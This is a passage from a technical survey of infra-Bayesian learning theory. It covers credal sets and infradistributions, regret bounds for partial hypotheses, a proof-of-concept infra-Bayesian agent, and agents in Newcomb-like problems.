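Credal sets are strict, in that an environment is either in the set or not. The 2018 essay also considers *fuzzy* sets, in which an environment μ belongs to the hypothesis to a degree φ(μ) between 0 and 1. The agent then evaluates a policy by the minimum, over all environments, of

E(μ, π)[U] + 1 − φ(μ).

If Murphy chooses an environment with a degree of 0.7, he has to give the agent a bonus of 0.3. He will choose it only if it hurts the agent by more than 0.3 compared with his other options.

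*Infradistributions* generalize credal sets further. Their elements are *a-measures*, each made up of a scaled probability measure m and a constant b that is at least 0. The value of a reward function f under an infradistribution is the smallest value of m(f) + b among its elements, where m(f) is the scaled expected value of f. In a credal set, every m is an ordinary probability distribution and every b is 0. Kosoy and Appel introduced the scale and the constant so that an agent could update on evidence without abandoning its earlier plans. They also define infra-Bayesian counterparts of priors, expected values and Bayes' theorem. They now recommend that beginners instead read Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which uses only credal sets for simplicity.

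They made another change because different sets of environments can allow the same results under every policy, which makes them the same hypothesis in practice. Suppose the agent presses one of two buttons and a light turns red or green. In one environment the first button gives red and the second gives green, and in another the colours are swapped. If the set contains both environments, either button may give either colour. Adding a third environment in which the light is always red doesn't change what might happen under any policy. They therefore defined a hypothesis as a function from policies to sets of possible results, which they called a *belief function* and Kosoy later renamed a *law*.

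### Every second bit

Suppose an agent predicts a sequence of bits one at a time and earns 1 for each correct prediction. Its only hypothesis is that every second bit is 1. The hypothesis implies nothing about the other bits, which may come from a process too complex for the agent to model.

The agent should predict 1 whenever it knows the bit. If it uses a deterministic rule for the rest, Murphy, who knows the rule, can make every unknown bit the opposite of the agent's prediction. The agent then predicts all of the known bits correctly and none of the unknown ones, so its guarantee is one half.

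If the agent instead predicts the unknown bits by flipping a fair coin that Murphy can't see, it will get half of them right on average, whatever Murphy chooses. Its guarantee is now 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2, or three quarters, in expectation. No policy can guarantee more, since Murphy could choose the unknown bits by flipping a fair coin of his own.

So the value of the hypothesis depends on whether the agent has a private source of randomness. Diffractor and Vanessa don't assume that it does. They use deterministic policies and treat any random number generator as part of the environment. The agent can request bits from the generator, but the generator may be biased, readable by others or missing. To get the three quarters, the agent needs a hypothesis under which its coin is fair and private. The same assumption would change Ingrid's decision. If she could answer by flipping a coin that Omega can't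 predict, she would be right half the time and gain 5 cents a round on average, so she should accept the bet.

Suppose that the bits are in fact all 1. Without a private coin, predicting 0 for every unknown bit has the same guarantee as predicting 1, namely one half. The maximin rule therefore does not distinguish a policy that will get every bit right from one that will get half of them wrong. Adding the hypothesis that all bits are 1 fixes this. The agent can then predict 1 until it sees a 0, and after that predict 1 only for the bits it knows. This policy learns both hypotheses and gets every bit right if they are all 1.

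### What the agent still needs to know

The learnability condition gives the agent no more than the best guarantee among the true hypotheses in its class. At least one hypothesis has to be true, so in a sense the agent is still assuming realizability. Adding the hypothesis that anything may happen trivially satisfies this assumption, but that hypothesis usually guarantees nothing. The class therefore needs to include a true hypothesis that is also useful.

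This is still a much weaker requirement than having the exact truth in the prior. Matolcsi's example is a sequence that has a 0 at every position divisible by a square number greater than 1, and a 1 everywhere else. Each 1 gives the agent a loss of 10, and playing Y gives a loss of 1, as before. A policy that plays Y for as long as the observations follow this sequence can have low regret in every environment of a classical class with finitely many states, because the sequence is so improbable in those environments. Now suppose the agent also considers the partial hypothesis that every position divisible by 4 or 9 has a 0, with the other positions left open.

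Under this hypothesis, Murphy can put a 1 in every open position, which is two thirds of all positions, for an average loss of about 6.67. He can also follow the sequence exactly. Only about 61% of its entries are 1s, but it makes the agent always play Y, for an average loss of about 7.08. Murphy therefore chooses the sequence, so the policy does about 0.41 worse than always playing X, and the gap doesn't shrink as γ approaches 1. The learnability condition therefore rules out the policy, even though no hypothesis in the class describes the whole sequence.

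This example is a best case for the restatement. As Matolcsi understood it, the main hope of infra-Bayesian learning is that a class small enough for an agent to hold would approximate every environment the agent is likely to meet well enough to prevent such failures. He considered it an open question whether such a class exists for the real world, and even what exactly that claim means. The survey's question is how Emmy should model her world. The restatement gives her a way to use a partial model, but not a way to find a good one.

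### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

An agent that prepares for the worst environment computes only a lower bound on how well it will do. As Diffractor and Vanessa note, it does better than this guarantee if the world is less hostile than Murphy. This is one reply to the objection that preparing for the worst is a bad policy when the world isn't adversarial. Another is that a narrower hypothesis can correct the pessimism, as happened with the sequence of 1s. In the bird's case, adding the hypothesis that lever B releases seeds at least 80% of the time makes B worth trying.

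How pessimistic an infra-Bayesian agent is depends on whether a bad possibility is a separate hypothesis or one of the options inside a hypothesis. Suppose a meteor may be about to hit the Earth. A long-term project is worth 1 if there is no meteor and 0 if there is. Saying goodbye to friends is worth 0.2 without a meteor and 0.1 with one. If a single credal set contains both cases, an agent following the maximin rule chooses the goodbyes, however unlikely the meteor is. If the meteor is a separate hypothesis with a weight of 0.01, the agent chooses the project, which has an expected value of 0.99, compared with 0.199 for the goodbyes. The theory doesn't determine which of these two ways to represent the meteor.

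Matolcsi's objection is harder to answer. He imagines an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. Then something unexpectedly good happens elsewhere in the world, and there is no longer any guarantee that the agent won't touch the stove.

A small example from Kosoy shows how this can happen. On each step, observation p adds no loss and observation q adds 1, while action a adds no loss and action b adds 0.1. The agent's hypothesis is that any sequence of observations is possible. Always taking action a is optimal. Taking b immediately after seeing p, and a otherwise, is also optimal. To make the agent incur the extra 0.1, Murphy would have to show it p and give up a loss of 1, so he always shows it q. In a world that happens to produce p every time, the second policy incurs an unnecessary loss of 0.1 on almost every step, yet its regret is zero.

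Kosoy accepted that a regret bound doesn't rule out touching the stove, but she thought the natural algorithms for satisfying such a bound wouldn't touch it. These algorithms periodically choose a hypothesis that fits the observations so far and follow the best policy for it, so they would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis favoured doing so. She also looked for a stricter condition that would exclude the wasteful policy, but when one hypothesis is a more specific version of another, both can be true, and in general no single policy is optimal for both. Action b might cause observation p, in which case the policy isn't wasteful. She tentatively suggested that an agent with a rich enough prior can never fully learn that touching the stove is bad, because touching it might always have some distant benefit.

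Matolcsi agreed that all agents have to explore and that the problem might be unavoidable. He still found it strange that a change in the weather could cancel a guarantee about a stove the agent already understood. Kosoy's first reply doesn't fully answer this objection, because it relies on good behavior from the algorithm that the regret condition doesn't require. Since the method starts from desiderata and treats algorithms as replaceable, it would be better if the condition itself required that behavior.

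A reader of Matolcsi's 2023 review asked whether ordinary Bayesian agents wouldn't do better in most circumstances, given how paranoid infra-Bayesian agents are. Matolcsi thought Kosoy would answer that Bayesianism isn't really an option, since nobody has complete hypotheses about the world. He was sceptical, because he suspected that an infra-Bayesian agent would also need unfeasibly detailed hypotheses to perform well. Overall, he thought infra-Bayesianism improves on classical learning theory for non-realizable environments, though he couldn't tell by how much. He also noted that there were only very preliminary results on games between infra-Bayesian agents, where the grain-of-truth problem arises.

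### Agnostic learning and simplicity priors

*Agnostic* learning is another way, besides credal sets, to deal with a truth outside the prior. It does not assume that any hypothesis is true, and the agent only has to do about as well as the best member of some fixed collection. According to Diffractor and Vanessa, classical results achieve this for learning from a fixed dataset and for online prediction, but there are few such results for reinforcement learning. Even for a Bayesian agent that only observes, the best result they found, by Cosma Shalizi, assumes that the world is ergodic, which roughly means that its long-run statistics settle down.

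Agnostic learning is harder for an agent than for a forecaster. A forecaster can check every rival forecast against the same data, while an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. In the earlier example of the two unmarked buttons, no agent can do as well as both the policy "press A" and the policy "press B" in every world, so agnostic reinforcement learning also has to exclude traps.

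The two approaches are also connected. Given any policy π, Kosoy's 2018 essay constructs a fuzzy hypothesis in which each environment's degree of membership is the reward that π would earn there. The agent gets a large bonus if Murphy chooses an environment where π does badly, so Murphy looks for one where π does much better than the agent. An agent that learns this hypothesis does at least about as well as π in every environment, which is an agnostic guarantee.

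A theory that uses credal sets isn't necessarily agnostic. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) instead uses them to describe how the source of the data may vary between training sets. It derives one set of bounds that assumes realizability and another that doesn't.

The other alternative is to keep a single Bayesian prior but make it broad and weight it towards simple hypotheses. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane (2011) considered sequences in which every second bit follows a computable rule and the rest are arbitrary, possibly uncomputable. They proved that a normalized version of Solomonoff's prior learns to predict the regular bits even if its hypotheses don't include the true sequence. The ordinary version can fail to learn them. As of 2023, it was unknown whether the predicted probability of 0 always converges to 80% when every second bit is instead random, with an 80% chance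 of being 0.

For agents that act, Matolcsi describes how a Bayesian prior can go wrong even without traps. The agent should always play X, but its observations spell out a Morse code message promising a large reward if it plays Y until turn 1,000. When the reward doesn't come, a new message promises a larger one at turn 10,000. Under some priors, the agent keeps believing these messages for about 18% of its expected lifespan. This requires quite a strange prior, and Matolcsi didn't know whether a simplicity prior restricted to environments without traps would be safe.

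He thought it shouldn't take a hard theorem to show that an ideal learner can notice that every second bit is 0. With credal sets no theorem is needed, since the pattern is itself one of the hypotheses. But someone has to include that hypothesis, whereas a learner using Solomonoff's prior finds the pattern without being given it. An agent could have both advantages by using a prior over partial hypotheses that favours those with short descriptions.

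## How fast partial hypotheses can be learned: regret bounds and experiments

The learnability condition only requires regret to vanish in the limit. An agent could satisfy it and still need longer than the age of the universe to learn anything, for example if it had to guess a long enough password. Credal sets are therefore a practical answer to non-realizability only if an agent can learn with them fast enough.

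In an ordinary bandit problem with K levers, the best algorithms have a total undiscounted regret over N rounds of at most a constant times √(KN), and no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Over a hundred times as many rounds, the total regret grows tenfold, so the average regret per round falls to a tenth. Partial hypotheses might seem much harder to learn, because nature can change its behaviour from one round to the next without violating them.

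### Bandits with a credal set for each arm

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proves that the √N rate survives for a large family of partial hypotheses. On each round the agent picks an arm x and observes an outcome y, and the two together determine the reward r(x, y). A hypothesis H assigns a credal set H(x) to every arm. When the agent picks x, nature draws the outcome from some distribution in H(x), and it can base its choice of distribution on the whole history. If H is true, the agent's regret over N rounds is

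N × [max over x of min over ζ in H(x) of E_ζ(r(x, y))] − V,

where V is the lowest expected total reward that nature can impose on the agent's policy without violating H.

One of Kosoy's examples is a computer that sets a small city's traffic lights each day. Two roads lead out of a residential area, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. The average number of trips on the third road is fixed but unknown, and so is the average total of trips to the beach and the cinema. The hypothesis leaves open how people divide their leisure trips, since this may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves. The computer gets the best guarantee by giving both intersections the same timing, because with different timings Murphy could send all the leisure traffic down the road with the longer wait. The best timing depends on the two unknown averages, which the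 computer has to learn.

The older theory of adversarial bandits also allows unpredictable rewards. But when there are infinitely many arms, it assumes that the reward varies regularly from arm to arm. This assumption can fail, since drivers might all switch roads when a red light passes some threshold, which would change the reward abruptly. Kosoy only assumes that the credal set varies regularly from arm to arm. But her standard is weaker, because she compares the agent with the best guarantee rather than with the arm that would have done best against nature's actual choices.

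Her algorithm, IUCB, is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but assumes the worst about anything that hypothesis leaves undetermined. It keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data, selects the one that guarantees the highest reward, and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome narrows the set. As long as the true hypothesis stays in the set, which is very likely, the selected hypothesis guarantees at least as much reward as the true one. If the agent earns that much, it has no regret. If it keeps earning less, the outcomes contradict the selected hypothesis, and the agent drops it.

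Up to logarithmic factors, the regret of IUCB is at most proportional to

R × S⁻¹ × D_Z² × D_W^(5/6) × √N,

plus a smaller term that depends on the range of the rewards. The number of arms doesn't appear, because the agent only ever plays arms that are best for some hypothesis. The table explains the other quantities and gives the slowest growth that Kosoy's lower bounds permit for each.

| Quantity | Meaning | In the upper bound | At least |
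|---|---|---|---|
| D_Z | Dimension of the space of hypotheses | D_Z² | D_Z |
| D_W | Number of independent equations in each hypothesis | D_W^(5/6) | Unknown |
| R | How much the hypotheses can magnify small errors | R | R^(1/3) |
| S | Sine of the angle between a credal set and the edge of the space of outcomes | 1/S | Almost 1/√S |

When S is small, an average outcome can almost satisfy a hypothesis's equations and still be far from every outcome the hypothesis allows. The agent is then slow to notice that the hypothesis is false.

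Hypotheses must be equations, which is an important restriction. "Trips to the beach and the cinema average 0.6 in total" is allowed, but "they average at least 0.6" is not. Kosoy shows that this requirement is hard to drop. She constructs bandits with arms on a sphere in D dimensions, whose hypotheses come arbitrarily close to being inequalities. The regret of every algorithm then grows at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)). For D = 21 this is N^0.9, which is about 250,000 after a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for √N. With only a few arms, an agent can use adversarial bandit algorithms instead, so the bird can still learn that a lever releases seeds at least 80% of the time. But inequalities are a natural way to express partial knowledge, so the difficulty of learning them when there are many arms is a real weakness.

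The agent can learn faster if false hypotheses are easy to refute. Suppose an overoptimistic hypothesis leads the agent to play an inferior arm. If the average outcomes it allows for that arm always differ from those the true hypothesis allows by at least some fixed amount g, the *gap*, regret grows only with the logarithm of N. Going from a thousand rounds to a million doubles the main term of this bound, while √N grows about 32-fold. But the constants can be enormous. For a repeated zero-sum game with three moves per player, the bound includes a factor of 9^(17/3), or about 255,000, divided by the gap.

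### The decision-estimation coefficient

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) ask which classes of partial hypotheses an agent can learn in general. Their models assign each decision a convex set of distributions over outcomes. On each of T rounds, an adversary who knows everything that has happened so far may choose any distribution in the set. To measure how hard a class is to learn, they adapt the *decision-estimation coefficient* (DEC), which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 for ordinary hypotheses.

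The idea is that a good decision either earns close to the maximum or helps the agent find out which model is true. Let M̄ be the agent's current estimate of how outcomes depend on decisions. Some models fit M̄ so well, for the decisions the agent is likely to make, that the agent will learn little about whether they are true. The DEC is the regret that the agent risks under such models when it randomizes its decisions in the best way. For partial hypotheses, Appel and Kosoy define it as

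DEC_ε(H, M̄) = min over p of max over μ of E[max f^M − f^M̄(a)], subject to E[D²(M̄(a) → M(a))] ≤ ε².

The agent draws its decision a from the distribution p, and μ is a weighting of the models M in the class H, with total weight at most 1. f^M(a) is the worst-case expected reward of decision a under M, so max f^M is the highest expected reward the agent can guarantee under M. D is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

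The arrow means the distance is measured from the estimate to the nearest distribution that M allows. For instance, if the estimate is a 60% chance of heads and M allows anything from 50% to 70%, the distance is 0, because observations that fit the estimate can't refute M. If a model's squared distance is twice the limit ε², its weight in μ can be one half, so half of its regret counts.

Suppose the bird estimates that each of its two levers releases seeds half the time. In one model in its class, lever A releases seeds at least 90% of the time and B's rate is left open. The other model swaps the levers. Under either model, the estimate falls 0.4 short of the best guarantee. If the bird always steps on A, the model about B is at a distance of 0, and the DEC formula gives 0.4. If the bird tosses a fair coin to choose a lever, both models have an average squared distance of about 0.053. For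 ε² = 0.01, the total weight on the two models can then be at most 0.01/0.053, or about 0.19, which reduces the regret term to about 0.076.

Randomizing helps much less in the password game. If there are 2^20 possible passwords, each complete guess is one decision, and the agent estimates that no guess works, then the DEC stays at its maximum of 1 until ε² falls below about one in a million.

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm estimates the outcomes, then picks the p that minimizes the DEC for its estimate. Its regret is at most

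2T × DEC_ε(H) + α + 2Tδ, with ε² = β/T.

DEC_ε(H) is the DEC for the worst possible estimate. β bounds the total error of the estimates, and α bounds the total amount by which they overstate the reward. Each bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The theory for ordinary hypotheses doesn't need a separate α, because accurate estimates can't overstate the reward by much, but with partial hypotheses they can. Suppose the true model is that a lever gives a reward of at least 0.7, and the actual reward is 0.8. An agent that keeps predicting 0.9 never contradicts the model, but it overstates the reward by 0.1 every time.

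Appel and Kosoy keep both quantities small by using an imaginary prediction market. Each model has a bettor who reliably makes money if the model is true and the market's odds conflict with it. Another bettor reliably makes money if the market overestimates the reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor who kept winning would end up with more than this total, so the odds can't stay wrong or too optimistic for long. For a finite class of |H| models, β is at most ln(2|H|/δ). With δ = 0.01, this is about 12 for a thousand models and 19 for a million. In announcing the paper, Appel and Kosoy connect the method to Garrabrant induction, a market-like way of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, named after the survey's co-author.

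Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound, but the gap between it and their upper bound is wider than in the theory for ordinary hypotheses. The table shows both bounds for different rates at which the DEC might shrink with ε, ignoring estimation errors and logarithmic factors.

| DEC shrinks like | Regret at most | Regret at least |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | No result |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
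| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

In the middle row, regret after a million rounds could be anywhere from about 1,000 to about 32,000, up to constants. The bounds still determine which classes have regret that grows like T^q for some q below 1. A class is learnable in this sense if its DEC shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the agent can estimate well enough, but not if the DEC shrinks more slowly than every power of ε. This requirement is stricter than the original learnability condition, which would accept a regret of T/ln T.

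### Episodes and open worlds

For the bandits from Kosoy's thesis, the new theory reduces the regret bound's dependence on dimension from D_Z² to D_Z, the same dependence as for ordinary linear bandits. With 100 dimensions, the bound becomes roughly 100 times smaller.

The other application is to tabular episodic problems, in which actions affect what happens later. *Episodic* means the agent takes h actions and then starts again from the beginning, and *tabular* means there are few enough states to list in a table. A hypothesis assigns each pair of state and action a set of distributions over the next state and the reward. Appel and Kosoy treat the agent's whole policy for an episode as one decision and everything it observes in the episode as one outcome. With S states, A actions and T episodes, the regret is at most about h × √(S³AT).

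The best earlier bound, by Tian and colleagues (2021), was h² × (SA)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). One factor of h comes from a weaker assumption about the size of the rewards. The new bound grows more slowly with T, but if we ignore that factor of h, constants and logarithms, it becomes smaller only after S⁷A episodes. For 10 states and 4 actions, that is 40 million.

This is the closest these bounds come to an agent in an open world. Appel and Kosoy motivate their framework with a household robot that can predict objects fairly well but not people, and the robot's hypotheses could leave people's behaviour unspecified. But the bound assumes that each episode starts afresh, so no mistake is permanent, whereas a real robot can break something permanently. The bound's factor of S³ also makes it too large to be useful if S has to count every situation the robot might encounter. Decisions and outcomes still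 pass through a fixed channel, so in the survey's terms the agent is more like Alexei than Emmy.

### Computing time

These regret bounds are stated in terms of the number of rounds and don't account for the computation between them. On every round, Appel and Kosoy's algorithm must solve an optimization problem over all ways of randomizing its decision and all weightings of the remaining models. They leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm for the episodic setting can achieve regret of √T times a factor polynomial in h, S and A. Other researchers have found such an algorithm for zero-sum games, but it must observe the opponent's actions, whereas an agent with a partial hypothesis sees the outcome but not which distribution Murphy chose.

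*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) calls a bandit learner efficient if it runs in time polynomial in T and in the size of the problem's description, and if its regret is at most T^q times a polynomial in that size, for some fixed q below 1.

An agent needs partial hypotheses largely because it can't compute complete ones. If learning partial hypotheses also takes an unrealistic amount of computation, they don't solve the agent's problem. The regret bounds therefore only partly answer the survey's question about agents smaller than their world. They show that such an agent could get enough data, but not that it could process the data in time.

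### Predictions that leave something open

Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studies a simpler setting without rewards or probabilities. The true hypothesis h\* assigns each situation x a set of possible labels. The learner predicts a set of labels α, then sees the actual label y. Its prediction is correct if

y ∈ α ⊆ h\*(x).

So α has to include what happens and exclude everything that the true hypothesis rules out. For example, physics limits how fast a car can accelerate, but the driver may do anything within that limit. In the earlier example, where every second bit is 1, the correct prediction for each of the other bits is "0 or 1". The learner needs neither a private coin nor a worst-case rule.

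Kosoy proves that, for every class of hypotheses, the worst-case number of mistakes over N rounds is either constant, proportional to √N or proportional to N, up to logarithmic factors. The result assumes that some hypothesis in the class is true.

Even a finite class can be much harder to learn than in ordinary online learning. Suppose there are 1,000 positions, and the label at each can be 0 or 1, except that at one unknown position it is always 1. A label of 1 fits every hypothesis, and a 0 rules out only one. Over a million rounds, even the best deterministic learner can make 999 mistakes. With 1,000 ordinary hypotheses, it never has to make more than 9, because it can predict so that each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining hypotheses. Also, if the learner keeps predicting "0 or 1" where only 1 is possible, it will never see a label that contradicts this overly cautious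 prediction.

### A working agent

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe their program as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. They tested it on bandits and Newcomb's problem.

The agent stores its beliefs as an infradistribution. This set can contain infinitely many a-measures, but a finite list is enough here because only the set's corners can determine its worst case. A programmer can combine hypotheses into a weighted mixture, which the agent averages over as a Bayesian would, or into a Knightian mixture, which has no weights and which the agent evaluates by its worst member. At each step the agent computes the worst-case value of each policy in a finite set, acts on the best one and updates its a-measures. The updates create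 no new corners, so the list of a-measures doesn't grow. With a single a-measure the agent should act like an ordinary Bayesian, and its results matched a Bayesian agent's exactly in four two-armed bandits.

In the interval bandit, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change at every step by an unknown mechanism, so past rewards don't help predict future ones. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays arm 2, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per step, and it doesn't switch even if arm 1 keeps giving more. At worst, it loses 0.3 per step compared with the better arm. A Bayesian who is certain that the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4 plays arm 1 and can lose 0.5 per step.

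However, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also play arm 2. The experiment shows that a Bayesian's choice depends on the prior, but not that the maximin rule is better than a sensible prior. The two rules disagree about the bird's earlier choice between lever A (0.5 to 0.6) and lever B (0.2 to 1). The maximin rule selects A, which can be up to 0.5 worse than B, while a Bayesian with a uniform prior selects B, which is at most 0.4 worse than A. So if regret is measured against the better lever, an agent that maximizes its guaranteed reward can have higher worst-case regret than a Bayesian.

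In the trap bandit, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The reported regrets imply that this chance is 1% per pull and that each run lasts 100 pulls. The traps in Kosoy's theory are irreversible, but here the agent can keep playing after the loss. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm is better, but none for whether the world is risky. A greedy Bayesian, which always takes the action with the highest expected reward, has probabilities for both.

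| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, expects 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster suffered by the Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but a Bayesian with the right prior did equally well. The prior didn't have to be exactly right. To a Bayesian who thinks the world is risky with probability q, the better arm is worth 0.7 − 10q per pull, compared with 0.3 for the other arm. Any Bayesian with q above 4% would therefore avoid the better arm once it knew which one that was. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage is that nobody has to choose q.

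That protection sacrifices a lot of reward when the world is usually safe. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to the regret, so a median regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 pulls of the worse arm out of 100. If only 1% of worlds are risky, the better arm yields an average of 0.6 per pull even counting the catastrophes, twice as much as the worse arm.

Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret remains linear, so it grows in proportion to the number of pulls. This is consistent with the √N bounds, which measure regret against the best guarantee under a true hypothesis, while the experiment measures it against the reward of someone who knows which world is real. An agent that allows for a risky world can guarantee only 0.3 per pull, and their agent gets about that much.

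The implementation is also limited to small sets of hypotheses and to problems with finitely many outcomes and no states, so it can't yet plan a sequence of actions. It always maximizes its worst-case value without exploring, unlike the algorithms that Kosoy and Appel analysed. To do better in safe worlds, it would need "the world is safe" as a separate hypothesis and a reason to test it. An optimistic algorithm like IUCB would try that hypothesis first, and in a risky world it would probably have to lose 1,000 to rule it out.

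## Newcomb's problem: environments that predict the agent's policy

It is clear what it would mean for the bird to step on the other lever, but less clear what it would mean for an embedded agent to act differently, and Demski and Garrabrant begin their discussion of decision theory with this problem. Emmy's choice is a fact about her world, so if she understands her own code well enough, she can work out what she will do. She then needs a way to reason about what would happen if she did otherwise, even though she can't.

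Other things in the agent's world may also be able to predict what it will do. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects the agent not to take an open box containing a small sum. The contents are fixed before the agent chooses, so taking both boxes always yields a little more than taking only the closed one. But agents who take both usually find the closed box empty.

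### The five-and-ten problem

The five-and-ten problem shows the difficulty without any predictor. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The usual way to evaluate an action is to calculate the expected payoff given that the agent takes it. If the agent already knows it will take the $10, it assigns probability zero to taking the $5, so the formula for the expected payoff of taking the $5 divides zero by zero.

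An agent that reasons by proof may do worse by taking the $5. Demski and Garrabrant's example is a program that knows its own code and the code of its universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes. The program spends some time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Surprisingly, it always finds such a proof if it searches for long enough.

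The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if the agent takes the $10 it gets $0". Suppose P is provable. The agent will find a proof and take the $5. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in standard logic "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's logic can prove this implication, and Löb's theorem states that a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. P is therefore provable, so the agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

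More thinking doesn't help the agent, because it hasn't made a logical mistake. P is true, but only because the agent acts on it. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P *spurious*, and they see the same pattern in agents that don't use proofs. A bad counterfactual makes an action look worthless, so the agent never takes it and never gets the feedback that would correct the counterfactual. Demski and Garrabrant admit their example is slightly rigged, since the program takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 by default. But they still want an account of how an agent should reason about actions it can prove it won't take.

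### AIXI in a repeated Newcomb's problem

In 2018 Kosoy hoped that learning, together with a solution to irreflexivity, would solve most such puzzles. She expected AIXI to learn to take only the closed box in a repeated Newcomb's problem. To see why, suppose the open box always contains 1 and the closed box contains either 10 or nothing.

AIXI feeds each possible action into the programs it considers, and it sees what was in the closed box only after it has chosen. A program that calculates the contents from AIXI's choice is therefore an ordinary hypothesis, even though the predictor filled the box before AIXI chose.

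Suppose AIXI takes both boxes in the first round and finds the closed box empty. That box may always be empty, in which case leaving the open box costs 1, or its contents may depend on the choice, in which case taking only the closed box gains 9 in every later round. With 1,000 equally important rounds left, it is worth trying one-boxing if the probability that the contents depend on the choice is more than about 1 in 9,000. After AIXI has tried each option several times, and found the closed box full whenever it took one box and empty whenever it took both, programs in which the contents don't depend on its choice must get longer and longer to fit the record. AIXI therefore settles on one-boxing, as if its choice put the money in the box.

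The five-and-ten problem doesn't arise for such an agent either, because AIXI never proves anything about its own action. But only agents outside the world, like Alexei, can avoid the problem this way. A world that contains such a powerful predictor isn't among AIXI's hypotheses, just as a world with two AIXIs isn't. A simple program summarizes that world well in this game, but AIXI has no guarantee that one will exist in the next game. This is why Kosoy tied decision theory to irreflexivity.

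A program of this kind also can't represent the version with two transparent boxes. In that version AIXI sees the money before it acts, so the program can't calculate the contents from the action. The contents depend on AIXI's policy, meaning what it would do in each situation. Environments whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy, and not only on its actions, are called *Newcombian*.

### What ordinary learners converge to

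Policy-dependence also occurs outside puzzles. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same either way, and the careful days probably look better. But if the manufacturer then makes every car drive carefully, people learn that they can cut in front of these cars, and trips take much longer than the experiment suggested.

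Bell and colleagues study *value-based* learners, such as Q-learning, which estimate the reward that follows each action and over time almost always take the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the open box contains 5 and the closed box contains 10 or nothing. The predictor knows the agent's probability of one-boxing, but not the outcome of each random draw, and it fills the closed box with that same probability.

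Suppose the agent one-boxes 90% of the time. The closed box is then full 90% of the time, so the agent averages 9 when it takes one box and 14 when it takes both. It therefore estimates that two-boxing is better and does it more often. When it one-boxes only half the time, the averages have fallen to 5 and 10, and two-boxing still looks better by 5. The agent ends up always taking both boxes and getting 5, though it would have got 10 by always taking one.

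Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's estimates become accurate and its policy converges, the policy must be *ratifiable*, which means that every action the agent takes is the best one given that it has that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always two-box. An agent that stops exploring can keep one-boxing, but only because it no longer finds out what two-boxing would give it.

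Some learners never converge to a policy. In Death in Damascus, Death goes to whichever of two cities he expects you to be in, and you survive by being in the other. Tossing a fair coin is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. Many learners, however, take the action that currently looks best and explore with a small probability that shrinks over time. At any given time, such a learner picks one of the cities with high probability, so Death goes there and the other city starts to look better. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which even learners that randomize more smoothly almost surely never converge.

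AIXI learns to one-box, while Q-learning can learn to two-box. The main difference is what the predictor knows. Bell and colleagues note that in the usual version of the problem, the predictor foresees the action itself and the agent can't randomize unpredictably. That version is an ordinary environment, where Q-learning would also learn to one-box. In their version, the predictor foresees the agent's policy but not its random draws. Those draws show the agent what an action brings while the prediction stays the same, but not what happens when the prediction changes too.

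An agent could avoid this mistake by comparing policies instead of actions, for instance by always one-boxing for a month and always two-boxing the next. Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds for episodic problems similarly treat the agent's whole policy for an episode as a single decision. But an agent has far more policies than actions, so it needs hypotheses about how the environment depends on its policy.

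### A reward for false predictions

Infra-Bayesianism can represent such hypotheses as sets of ordinary environments. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, the third post in the original infra-Bayesianism sequence, does this by making a copy of the environment for each policy the agent might have, with that policy fixed as the predictor's prediction. The hypothesis is the set of these copies, and Murphy picks one of them.

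In Newcomb's problem with payoffs of 1 and 10, there are two copies. Having two copies isn't enough to make the agent one-box, because nothing yet requires the prediction to be accurate, so Murphy can choose it regardless of what the agent does. One-boxing then guarantees only 0 and two-boxing guarantees 1, so the maximin rule selects two-boxing.

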